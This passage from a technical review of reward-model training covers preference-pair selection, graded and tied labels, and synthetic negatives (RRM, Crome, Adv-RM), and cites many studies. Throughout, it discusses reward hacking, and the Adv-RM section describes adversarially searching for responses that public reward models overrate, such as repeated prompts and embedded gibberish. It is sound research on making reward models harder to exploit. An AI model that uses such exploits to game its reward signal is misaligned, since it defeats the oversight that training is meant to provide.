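In practice the rejected response comes from the same N samples as the chosen one, so the chosen response is always better and the Bradley-Terry loss has no finite minimum. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the rewards have a fixed limit, the learned gaps approach those in the formula as N grows.

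When a policy writes far more than three different answers, as most do, best-versus-random pairs give the smallest reward gaps between the top responses. With N = 8, the formula puts the 99th and 90th percentiles about 0.7 apart and the 20th and 10th percentiles 4.9 apart. The chosen responses are excellent, but the data does little to separate excellent responses from merely good ones, and Zhang and colleagues' argument requires that separation.

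Experiments support the trade-off between gaps and coverage. On artificial data, a larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. Pukdee and colleagues then used responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with an existing reward model as the true reward. About 2,000 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as about 8,000 with N = 2, so the larger N needed a quarter as many labels but twice as many responses. In this experiment, N = 2 matched the accuracy of the larger N given enough data but did not exceed it.

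The team also changed the mix of responses that entered the best-of-four selection, using 512 pairs for each reward model. Adding more high-scoring responses lowered accuracy on all three datasets, which covered safety, school mathematics and general requests. Adding more low-scoring responses raised accuracy on the safety dataset. In the theory, the gap between two responses grows with the share of candidates that fall between them. When nearly all candidates are excellent, few fall between a harmful answer and an acceptable one, so the gap between them is small.

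These results do not contradict the argument about the top of the range, because the test pairs covered more than the top and the team trained no policy. A reward model could lose accuracy on average pairs and still guide a strong policy better, but only if it gained accuracy on the responses that policy writes.

### Extra levels at the top and at the bottom

A graded comparison doesn't show how good either response is. "Slightly better" can describe two excellent answers or two poor ones. When Meta dropped the two lowest grades of preference from Llama 3's reward model data, it removed close pairs of both kinds. Quality tiers or ratings of single responses would let a developer keep the close pairs of excellent answers and discard those of poor ones.

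If a policy already answers the winter question correctly, dividing correct answers into "good" and "excellent" would give it something to improve, while dividing false answers into "partly false" and "completely false" would change little. The scale can therefore have few levels at the bottom, but the reward model still needs comparisons between bad and good answers, because a bad answer with a high score does the most damage. A weak policy also needs more levels at the bottom until it has learned to avoid its worst answers.

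However, pairs of top responses that are close in quality are hard to learn from. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and used DPO to train policies on pairs from 21 combinations of score levels. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen response scored two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected response two below. The win rate was 34.6% when the rejected response scored one standard deviation above the mean. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also reports that DPO works better with wide score gaps. Neither study directly tested a reward model trained on such pairs. The labels also came from automatic scores, which may rank two excellent responses almost at random.

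People find these distinctions harder too. Anthropic's retrained reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between early models' responses, but on only 67% of those between responses from its later policies. Extra levels at the top are useful only if annotators can apply them consistently. Otherwise the reward model learns to score equally good responses differently, and a policy can exploit the difference in scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models already make such distinctions. It proposes grouping a trained model's scores into a few levels, based on how much the scores vary when random parts of the network are switched off. Policies trained on the coarser rewards were better and showed less reward hacking.

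## Synthetic negatives in RRM, Crome and Adv-RM

Comparisons among excellent responses can't correct a reward model that overrates a few bad ones. Comparisons that rank the overrated responses below better ones would help, but annotators can only provide them once someone has found those responses. Several teams have therefore constructed synthetic comparisons. RRM reuses responses to other prompts, Crome has a language model edit one quality of a response, and Adv-RM trains a generator to write responses that the reward model overrates.

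All three methods keep binary labels, though RRM and Crome add ties. They therefore test which contrasts a reward model needs in its training data, not how many levels of quality a label should distinguish.

### RRM: responses borrowed from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts from a causal diagram of how a preference label arises. The prompt and the two responses determine a signal S, which measures how much better one response serves the prompt. The responses alone determine an artefact A, such as a difference in length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. S influences the label and A may too, but in a good reward model A would have no influence.

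Ordinary preference data often can't settle the question, because S and A occur together. If 80% of the preferred responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always preferring the longer response. It can do this without using the prompt, since both responses in each pair answer the same one.

To break this link, RRM shuffles the dataset twice, so that each prompt also receives the chosen and rejected responses of two other prompts. Three rules label the resulting pairs:

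- If both responses belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie.

Suppose the prompt is the question about winter, with A (the full explanation) chosen and D (the false answer) rejected, and one of the borrowed pairs answers a question about tax. A and D each beat both tax answers, because even a false answer about winter is more relevant than a perfect one about tax. The two tax answers tie, however much they differ in quality. Each original pair yields 14 new pairs, eight with a winner and six ties.

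This balances every artefact without anyone having to identify them. In the pairs with a winner, each response wins four times under its own prompt and loses four times under other prompts, so no feature of the response alone can predict whether it wins. Suppose all chosen responses have 200 words and all rejected ones have 100. In the original data, preferring the longer response is always right. In the enlarged data, the two responses differ in length in nine of every 15 pairs, and the longer one wins three of these, loses two and ties four.

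Training on these pairs need not remove the influence of A on the label, although Liu and colleagues conclude that it does. A reward model could score every off-topic response 0 and every on-topic response 1,000 plus its length. It would get all 15 labels right and still score the longer of two relevant answers higher. The augmentation penalizes a crude preference for length but doesn't rule out one that applies only to relevant answers, so whether the method works is an empirical question.

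The experiments used 700,000 preference pairs and Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter model, which took two responses together as input and predicted the better one. Liu and colleagues first trained a plain reward model, then kept only the new pairs on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, bringing the total to 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came from Chat-Hard (51.5% to 65.6%) and Safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

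They also tested how well the reward models guide policies, using best-of-N sampling and DPO. For DPO, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst. ODIN, the comparison method, trains a reward model to separate length from quality. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, with win rates against GPT-4 in per cent.

| Reward model | Policy | Win rate, corrected for length | Win rate | Characters per answer |
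|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Best of 8 | 36.9 | 50.1 | 3,072 |
| RRM | Best of 8 | 47.7 | 53.2 | 1,770 |
| Plain | Best of 64 | 40.5 | 57.6 | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.8 | 63.0 | 1,770 |
| Plain | DPO | 33.5 | 41.1 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.3 | 37.1 | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.7 | 43.2 | 1,722 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.5 | 43.3 | 1,723 |

The DPO policy's win rate rose 19 points with correction for length but only 2 without it. Its answers won about as often as the plain policy's and were 29% shorter, so most of the improvement came from removing padding. Some of it probably had another source, because RRM also beat ODIN, which targets only length, both with and without the correction. On MT-Bench, however, ODIN scored 8.39 and RRM 8.31, compared with 7.27 for the plain reward model.

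Training without the ties barely changed the AlpacaEval scores and slightly raised the MT-Bench score, to 8.44. This makes sense if the pairs with a winner already balance the artefacts.

DPO is also a mild test of a reward model's resistance to reward hacking. The reward model labels a fixed set of responses once, so the policy can't keep generating new responses that exploit its errors, and final scores don't show whether performance would have declined in a longer run.

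Liu and colleagues then planted an artefact by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses, and retrained both reward models. At test time they added the same words to between 5% and 50% of newly sampled responses and used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the plain model did. A similar test with an emoji gave the same result. The test artefact was identical to the training artefact, so these experiments show that RRM can resist a shortcut present in its own training data, but not how it handles one that a policy learns later.

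The rules can also train the reward model to misjudge qualities that matter whatever the prompt, such as harmlessness. If the rejected response to a dangerous request is harmful, RRM still labels it better than a harmless response written for another prompt. If both responses were written for other prompts, RRM labels them a tie, even when one is harmful and the other is not. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest filtering such pairs with a separate safety model.

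### Crome: edits to one quality at a time

RRM's negatives are easy to recognise as off-topic, so a reward model learns little from them about what separates two relevant answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduced Crome to supply that contrast. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a prompt with its two responses and names five qualities that should decide between them. It then edits one quality at a time, making the chosen response worse or the rejected response better. Each edited response forms a pair with its original.

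In one example, the user asks for a table of two possible causes of global warming, and Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as qualities of a good answer. To make the chosen response less accurate, Gemini edits it to say that greenhouse gases make the sky brighter, instead of trapping heat, and that global warming has one cause instead of many. The original should score higher than this edited version. To make the rejected response more accurate, Gemini adds explanations of how the gases trap heat and why dark surfaces absorb more sunlight, so the edited version should score higher than the original.

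A language model also checks the edits and discards any that fail to change the intended quality or that change other qualities too. In this example, it discarded one of the ten edits, which tried to make the rejected response more concise.

The accuracy improvement also made the response longer. A reward model trained only on such edits could learn that longer is better, or learn to recognise the editing itself. Crome therefore adds neutral pairs, which take two responses to the same prompt and attach them to an unrelated one. In an example from the 2026 version of the paper, two summaries of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, appear under a programmer's question about two standards for serial cables. Neither summary helps the programmer, so the pair is a tie, and the reward model should ignore any difference in length or style. Training gives the pair a soft label of 0.5, so the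 loss is lowest when the two responses have equal scores. (The combined formula in the paper has an extra minus sign that would reward a wide gap.)

Neutral pairs have the same weakness as RRM, since a reward model can ignore length in irrelevant answers and still favour it in relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, with ideal edits, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. But the proof assumes that changing a quality never changes an irrelevant feature, and the accuracy edit above did change one.

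The division between qualities and artefacts also depends on Gemini's judgment. For the global warming table, Gemini counts a short introductory sentence as a format improvement, but elsewhere the paper treats a polite opening such as "Sure, I can help you with that" as an artefact that reward models wrongly favour.

### What Crome's edits and neutral pairs add

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 pairs, and on an enlarged set about 3.5 times that size. They compared Crome with a plain reward model and with RRM, using both a pairwise model that reads two responses together and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. They tested the models on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's pairs in ways that should not change which response is better, such as by adding quotation marks, typos or irrelevant code. The figures are percentage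 accuracies for models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT.

| Reward model | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, pairwise | 74.6 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 60.0 |
| RRM, pairwise | 75.2 | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Crome, pairwise | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 72.7 |
| Plain, Bradley-Terry | 74.6 | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 61.5 |
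| RRM, Bradley-Terry | 74.8 | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 65.7 |
| Crome, Bradley-Terry | 74.0 | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 69.8 |

Crome was the least accurate of the three on held-out pairs from the training dataset, although it did best on both outside benchmarks. The averages varied little across three training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Crome was not trained on the alterations in reWordBench, so this is a better test than RRM's planted phrase. But much of Crome's lead on reWordBench comes from its higher accuracy on the unaltered pairs. By the paper's calculation, the alterations reduce the pairwise model's accuracy by 19.8% when it is trained with Crome and 21.5% when it is trained with RRM, a modest difference in robustness.

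Some of the gain probably comes from Gemini's knowledge, which reaches the reward model through the edits. When the team replaced Gemini with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, the pairwise model's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method's strength doesn't come only from the editor's knowledge. The remaining lead does show that the method works with a weaker editor, but the drop shows that the editor matters too.

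To separate the effects of the two kinds of pair, the team trained a version with edits but no neutral pairs. It did worse on both benchmarks than every version with neutral pairs. They also tried two other kinds of neutral pair: paraphrases of the same response, and rejected responses rewritten to match the chosen response's content while keeping their own style. The rewritten responses worked best on reWordBench, and the unrelated prompts worked best on RewardBench.

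Ties therefore helped Crome but did almost nothing for RRM, probably because RRM's other pairs are already balanced, whereas Crome's edits also change length and style, which the ties can correct for. The ablation does not include a version with neutral pairs but no edits. RRM is the closest substitute, and its lower scores suggest that the edits matter too.

For the best-of-N test, Gemma-2-9B-IT answered RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, and GPT-4 compared the responses that different reward models picked. With N = 4, Crome's choice beat RRM's in 28% of cases and lost in 14%. With N = 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. The paper presents this as an advantage that holds as N grows. Excluding ties, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons at every N, so its advantage held but didn't widen. Ties became rarer as N grew, presumably because the reward models more often picked different responses. The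 team also instructed GPT-4 to judge content and largely ignore length, format and politeness, which is close to what they trained Crome to do.

A test on harmful prompts shows some decline under pressure. The table gives the percentage of these prompts on which a safety classifier judged that the selected response complied.

| N | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
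| 8 | 38.5 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| 32 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 39.4 |

Stronger selection made the responses less safe with all three reward models. Crome reduced the drop in safety from 9.4 points to 7.2. Refusals of harmless prompts fell by similar amounts for the plain model and Crome, so selection seems to have favoured compliance in general.

The 2025 version of the paper does not test any trained policies. The 2026 version adds policies trained with DPO and reports that the policies trained using Crome did better on AlpacaEval 2.0 than those trained using the baselines. RRM's policies were also trained with DPO, which optimizes less strongly against a reward model than a long reinforcement learning run does.

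### Adv-RM: negatives that the reward model overrates

RRM and Crome both use a plain reward model to discard easy pairs, but neither searches for the reward model's own mistakes before constructing pairs. Adv-RM, introduced in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), searches for them directly. It uses reinforcement learning to train a generator whose responses score highly with the target reward model but poorly with a second one. Each such response becomes the rejected half of a new pair, with no labeling by annotators. The chosen half is an ordinary response from the starting model that the target scores above average.

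The generator found serious errors even in large public reward models. Four annotators compared its responses with ordinary ones for 50 prompts per reward model, without knowing which method had produced them. They confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse response 100% of the time for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. One model rewarded responses that repeated the prompt, another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third overrated text without punctuation. An attack on one model seldom worked on another, so a fixed list of bad responses would not protect them all.

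Disagreement between two reward models is informative only in extreme cases. Its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on the generator's responses. This helps explain why Adv-RM might do better than an ensemble, a group of reward models that score each response together. One common ensemble method subtracts the models' disagreement from their average score throughout policy training, but for most responses that penalty is close to noise. Adv-RM uses disagreement only to find bad responses and then trains the reward model on them.

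The team added about 1,000 of these pairs to HelpSteer2-Preference, retrained the reward model from scratch, and repeated the search once. After two rounds, the generator no longer succeeded. They then used RLOO to train policies based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two settings.

In the synthetic setting, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward served as the gold reward and relabelled the training data. With Adv-RM, the policy's gold score peaked only slightly higher than with a plain reward model, but the score fell much less afterwards. Adv-RM matched or beat every baseline, including RRM and two ensembles, one that averaged its models' scores and one that also subtracted the disagreement between them.

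In the second setting, the reward models learned from the original human preferences, and three other models judged the policies on 128 held-out prompts. The policy trained against the hardened reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as the policy trained against the plain one. It was also more stable than the policies trained against either ensemble. RRM was a strong baseline, but its policy declined sooner than Adv-RM's. Since RRM added at least as many pairs as the original dataset contained, the amount of extra data can't explain Adv-RM's advantage.

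This is the most direct evidence of the three, because the policies trained long enough to exploit the plain reward model and the team tracked their quality throughout. The difference between the plain and hardened reward models barely showed on RewardBench, where they scored 83.3% and 84.0% respectively.

Only models judged the trained policies, and they can miss errors that people notice. In the attacks against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the errors, while the annotators confirmed 83%. Part of that gap may arise because Llama 405B's verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the responses swapped places. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which also judged the policies, comes from the HelpSteer2-Preference project and shares its preference data with the reward models under test.

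The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of robustness. Every new pair favours an ordinary response from the starting model, so the reward model may partly learn to prefer responses that resemble the starting model's. That would act like a KL penalty, so the policy would move away from the starting model more slowly and take more steps to reach the point of decline. The slightly higher peak suggests that Adv-RM does more than slow the policy down. Comparing gold scores at equal KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did, would show how much more.

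The policies found their own exploits, so this test does not depend on planted artefacts. But the generator and the policies began from the same model and used the same training algorithm, so they may find similar weaknesses. A policy based on a different model would be a harder test.

Policy performance was highest with about 1,000 added pairs and fell with more, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to overfitting on similar responses. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training, and it misses any bad response that both reward models overrate. Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, propose a search that relies on the reward model's own scores instead. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that adversarial training can reduce reward hacking and also protect search systems, which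 score text too.

### Constructed failures on a real robot

Robots allow a test whose outcome doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) adapted a reward model that estimates from video how much of a task a robot has completed. They compared four sources of failures: an operator guiding the robot arm through mistakes, the policy's own attempts, videos of a person making mistakes by hand, and scripted mistakes in a simulation of the scene. They then used reinforcement learning to improve a policy on three tasks and counted successes in 20 trials per task.

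The average success rate was 40% with the original reward model and between 60% and 73% with the adapted ones. Failures that an operator staged on the robot gave the best result. Human videos and simulated failures came close, although neither looks much like the robot's own attempts. With 60 trials per reward model, each average has a standard error of about 6 points, which is too large to rank the four sources reliably.

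The cup-stacking task shows how a missing contrast can harm training. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and the original reward model scored the task as about half complete before anything had moved. Training against that model reduced the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the failures, because the adapted reward models also learned from successful demonstrations of the same tasks. The reward during training also included a person's judgment of whether each attempt succeeded, which limited how far the policy could exploit the reward model. The improvement was often hard to predict from the reward model's scores on recorded attempts. For example, the model adapted on simulated failures gave one failed pouring attempt similar scores to the original model's, yet the policy trained against it succeeded in 60% of pouring trials, compared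 with 35% for the policy trained against the original.

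## Ties as a training signal

A tie records that two responses are equally good. Training on a tie pushes their rewards closer together, whereas training on a binary label only pushes rewards apart. Developers often discard ties, and some, like Meta with Llama 2, do not let annotators declare them. Two recent projects use ties to make reward models harder to exploit. SoliReward (December 2025) uses them to even out the scores of good videos, and Selective Tie Learning (October 2026) adds tied pairs that differ only in something irrelevant.

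### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in two ways, Rao and Kupper in 1967 and Davidson in 1970. Let s be the reward gap r(A) − r(B). Rao and Kupper assumed that an annotator perceives this gap with some random error and declares a tie when the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold α:

- P(A wins) = σ(s − α)
- P(B wins) = σ(−s − α)
- P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

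This is ordinal regression with three grades, where a tie is the zero grade. Davidson instead required that ties leave the ratio of A's wins to B's wins unchanged, at e^s, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

- P(A wins) = e^(s/2) / (e^(s/2) + e^(−s/2) + 2ν)
- P(B wins) = e^(−s/2) / (e^(s/2) + e^(−s/2) + 2ν)
- P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(s/2) + e^(−s/2) + 2ν)

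*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets α = log 3 and ν = 1, so that two equal responses tie half the time. The table shows what the models predict with these settings when A scores 2 higher than B. The last column gives the gradient's size if the annotator declares a tie. The Bradley-Terry model has no tie outcome, so its gradient is for a soft label of 0.5, which Crome uses for its neutral pairs.

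| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Gradient from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.88 | – | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Davidson | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

In all three cases, the gradient lowers A's score as much as it raises B's. It is zero when the scores are equal and grows with the gap between them, approaching 1 in the Rao-Kupper model and ½ in the other two.

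The harm from discarding ties depends on which tie model holds. If the true gap between A and B is 2, then under Davidson's model A wins e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as B among the remaining pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model still learns the right gap. Under Rao and Kupper's model, A wins 16 times as often, and the Bradley-Terry model learns a gap of 2.8.

### Forcing a choice between equal responses

Making annotators choose a winner has the opposite effect. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that if annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model but pick a winner at random when they would have declared a tie, the Bradley-Terry model learns reward gaps that are too small, however much data it has. With α = log 3, a true gap of 2 becomes 1.6.

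Liu and colleagues had no human tie labels to test the idea on, which they call the main limitation of their work. They asked two language models whether the responses in each pair of a public Anthropic dataset were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 marked 847 as ties and Qwen2 marked 3,553, so the labels depended heavily on which model assigned them. The researchers then trained policies with ordinary DPO and with a version based on the Rao-Kupper model, which accounts for ties. The Rao-Kupper policy won more often as the share of ties in the data rose, and clearly more than half the time when all the pairs were ties.

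That last result is weaker than it looks. DPO normally starts from a copy of the reference model, where all reward gaps are zero and a tie produces no gradient. A policy trained only on ties should therefore barely change, so the comparison may mainly show that learning arbitrary preferences makes a model worse.

Chen and colleagues found similar harm in translation and summarisation. For translation, they built ties from pairs with nearly identical automatic quality scores. Ordinary DPO, which had to treat one translation in each tie as the winner, performed worse once they added these pairs. With either tie model, performance did not drop and the policy stayed closer to its starting point.

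Adding ties to the training data, with the Rao-Kupper model, shrank the reward gaps on tied pairs more than those on pairs with a clear preference. On new Chinese-English translations, the standard deviation of the gaps on tied pairs fell from 13.2 to 1.3, while the average gap on clear pairs fell from 8.2 to 2.9. The reward model recognised 72% of ties, up from 33%, and 75% of clear preferences, down from 87%. Its overall accuracy in telling the two apart rose from 60% to 73%.

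### SoliReward and peaks among good videos

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train reward models for video generation. Their annotators watch one video at a time and mark it pass or fail on a single quality, such as whether a body looks deformed or whether objects obey physics. When five annotators labelled the same sample, they agreed on 77% of these labels but on only 55% of comparisons between two videos.

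Every passing video then counts as better than every failing one, even if they came from different prompts. Pairing across prompts makes it possible to use prompts with only one video, and it did not reduce accuracy. On videos from other generators, accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 79.2% for pairs from the same prompt. However, the reward model could learn which prompts are easy, since a video of a mountain can't have a deformed hand. This matters less in reinforcement learning, which here compares only videos made for the same prompt.

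Pass-fail pairs put almost no limit on the score differences between passing videos. Suppose a failing video scores −2 and two equally good passing videos score 1 and 6. The second scores higher because it has a glossy look that happened to be common among passes. The losses on the two pass-fail pairs are only 0.05 and 0.0003, so training barely changes any of the scores. A generator trained against this reward model will learn to produce the glossy look because it raises the score.

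Lian and colleagues therefore add pairs of passing videos with a soft label of 0.5, which pulls their scores together. In the example, the gradient from such a pair is 0.49, about ten times the larger of the two pass-fail gradients. The training data had 350,000 pass-fail pairs and 150,000 of these ties.

The reinforcement learning algorithm makes reward peaks more harmful. It generates a group of videos for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each video's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If a good video with a glossy look scores 6, two good videos without it score 1 each, and a bad video scores −2, the results are 1.6, −0.2, −0.2 and −1.2. Training then makes the two good videos without the glossy look slightly less likely. If all three good videos score 2 instead, each gets 0.6 and the bad one gets −1.7. Ties help less when the whole group is good, because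 dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences.

The team trained HunyuanVideo, Tencent's video generator, against three versions of the reward model. Human fidelity is a benchmark score for how realistic the generated people look, and a separate reward model scores motion quality.

| Training of the reward model | Accuracy (%) | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
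| No ties | 77.6 | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| Ties between passes and between fails | 77.8 | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| Ties between passes only | 78.3 | 0.900 | 0.33 |
| (Generator before training) | – | 0.843 | −0.10 |

Comparing the first and third rows isolates the effect of ties between passing videos. Adding these ties barely changed accuracy but more than doubled the gain in human fidelity, from 0.027 to 0.057. With a different reward model architecture, the same change raised fidelity from 0.867 to 0.886. This evidence is better than that from most tests of richer labels because it comes from generators trained with reinforcement learning.

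About four fifths of the improvement in the main experiment came from keeping a person's identity stable through the video, while the anatomy score hardly changed. Identity would also stay more stable if people moved less, and the results include no measure of movement. The team reported only final scores, without error bars, so the results do not show whether ties delayed a decline in quality. The explanation based on reward peaks is plausible, and the team found that the highest-ranked videos stood out less from their groups, but it did not track the learned reward against an independent one during training.

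The second row supports the team's view that two failing videos are not a real tie, since one may have a sixth finger and the other a melting face. However, that version also switched to the Rao-Kupper loss, so the comparison does not show which change made the results worse.

The Rao-Kupper version follows *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), whose annotators compared 182,000 pairs of videos and declared some of them ties. With plain Bradley-Terry training, many tied pairs had sizeable reward gaps. With the Rao-Kupper loss, the gaps for tied pairs clustered near zero, while pairs with a clear preference kept wide gaps. The team warns that its reward model can still give high scores to videos that people find much worse. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same loss to train a video reward model.

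### Ties that differ only in irrelevant content

Two passing videos can differ in many ways, and a tie between them discourages the reward model from using any of the differences. A more precise tie pairs two items that differ only in the feature the model should ignore. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) call training on such pairs "tie training". They show that a model learns a shortcut if winners have more of some irrelevant feature on average, or if the feature varies together with real quality. More data from the same source does not help, because it has the same patterns. Ties between items with equal content but different irrelevant features weaken the shortcut without directly affecting what the model learns about content.

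If the longer response wins in 80% of pairs, a reward model whose only input is length learns a gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favour of the longer response. If a developer adds an equal number of ties between responses of different lengths and picks each winner by a coin flip, the longer response wins 65% of the time and the gap falls to 0.62. With three times as many ties as ordinary pairs, the gap falls to 0.30. Adding more ties keeps shrinking it but never removes it completely. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) similarly argues that randomly labelled ties leave the bias of the original pairs in place, and labels its own synthetic pairs in one direction to cancel that bias.

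Large numbers of ties make training slower, so Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, look for the most useful ones:

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs.
2. Copy the winner from some of these pairs and change only its irrelevant features. Each original and its copy form a candidate tie.
3. Measure the reward gap the model gives each tie, and keep the ties with the widest gaps.
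4. Train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties, with a coin flip deciding each tie's winner.

The third step is included because a tie has no gradient if the model already scores both responses equally. If the irrelevant differences follow a normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie with gap m is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), so a tie with a gap of 4 has about eight times the expected benefit of one with a gap of 1. The team also tried a more compute-intensive method that uses gradients to estimate each tie's effect on the shortcut, with similar results overall.

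In the synthetic experiment, each response had ten core features that reflected its quality and ten spurious ones that tracked quality only in the training data. The labels depended on quality alone. A linear model trained on 1,000 pairs reached 71.0% accuracy on test data where the spurious features carried no information. Adding 100 random ties raised this to 77.1%, while adding 100 selected ties instead raised it to 80.2%, about as much as 300 random ones. Adding all 500 candidate ties raised it to 81.1%. On test data that resembled the training data, however, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.2%, so a developer who tested only on such data would have rejected the better model. In a small neural reward model, 500 selected ties helped more than 1,500 random ones.

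Moya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on two tasks. In the first, the model recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determine which is better, but better hotels in the training data also tend to have newer buildings, larger lobbies and five other irrelevant advantages. In the second, the safe response to a prompt is always the right choice, and it usually contains more blue diamond emojis. Each tie pairs a hotel with a copy that has another hotel's irrelevant details, or a safe response with a copy that has no emojis. The figures are percentage accuracies on test pairs where the irrelevant features either don't predict the right choice or favour the wrong one.

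| Ties added to 5,000 pairs | Hotels, no information | Hotels, wrong way | Emojis, no information | Emojis, wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 30.5 | 71.1 | – |
| 500 at random | 85.7 | 74.6 | 77.5 | 59.3 |
| 500 selected | 92.9 | 92.1 | 81.3 | 68.4 |
| All 2,000 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 84.0 | 75.5 |

Selecting ties made each one more useful, but using all of them worked best. Selection therefore saves computation, but it saved little labeling effort here because a simple rule had produced the ties. It would be more useful if people had to check that each pair was equal. On data like the training data, training on all 2,000 ties left accuracy unchanged for hotels and reduced it from 96.1% to 92.6% for emojis.

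Retraining from scratch also mattered. When the team instead continued training the first model with all the ties added, the model reached only 80.2% on hotels with misleading features.

These tests show that ties can remove a known shortcut, but not that ties prevent reward hacking. The team measured only which of two given responses a model favoured, not what the trained policies wrote. A policy may also find a shortcut that nobody thought to put in the ties.

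### When a tie does not mean equal quality

Ties declared by human annotators are more ambiguous than constructed ones. An annotator may declare a tie because the responses are equal, because neither seems worth reading closely, or because each has a merit the other lacks. In the winter example, A's detail and B's brevity may cancel out. Training on that tie teaches the reward model to balance the two merits, but the label does not record that some readers strongly prefer A and others strongly prefer B. Labeling each quality separately, as both video projects do, avoids part of this problem.

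Ties caused by fatigue make the reward model underestimate real differences. Suppose everyone who reads carefully prefers A to the false answer D, but 10% of annotators are tired and declare a tie. With soft labels, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9. If 30% declare a tie, the gap falls to 1.7. The model still ranks A above D, but if annotators tire mostly on long responses, it will learn smaller differences between long responses than between short ones.

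Data from public sites where users compare chatbots suggest that ties contain information. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), ties are more common between models of similar strength, with a correlation of −0.58 between the tie rate and the difference in strength. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that ties are also about 1.4 times as likely on very easy questions, and that ignoring ties makes model ratings predict later results better. This is less of a problem for a reward model, because two correct answers to an easy question should get equal scores even though they are weak evidence of which chatbot is stronger.

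Language models may be poor substitutes for human annotators when ties are allowed. In *GenArena* (2026), a model judging generated images often declared a tie when the comparison was difficult. On pairs where people had a preference, it agreed with them only 54.9% of the time.

The right number of ties also depends on how good the policy already is. SoliReward evens out scores among good videos, while Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward model most needs to distinguish between the best responses. Both can be right, because some differences in score among the best responses reflect shortcuts and others reflect real differences in quality. Lian and colleagues suggest checking whether any two responses that pass a given criterion are equally good on it, or differ only negligibly. This is probably true of a criterion like "the hand is not deformed", but may not be true of "follows the prompt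 well".

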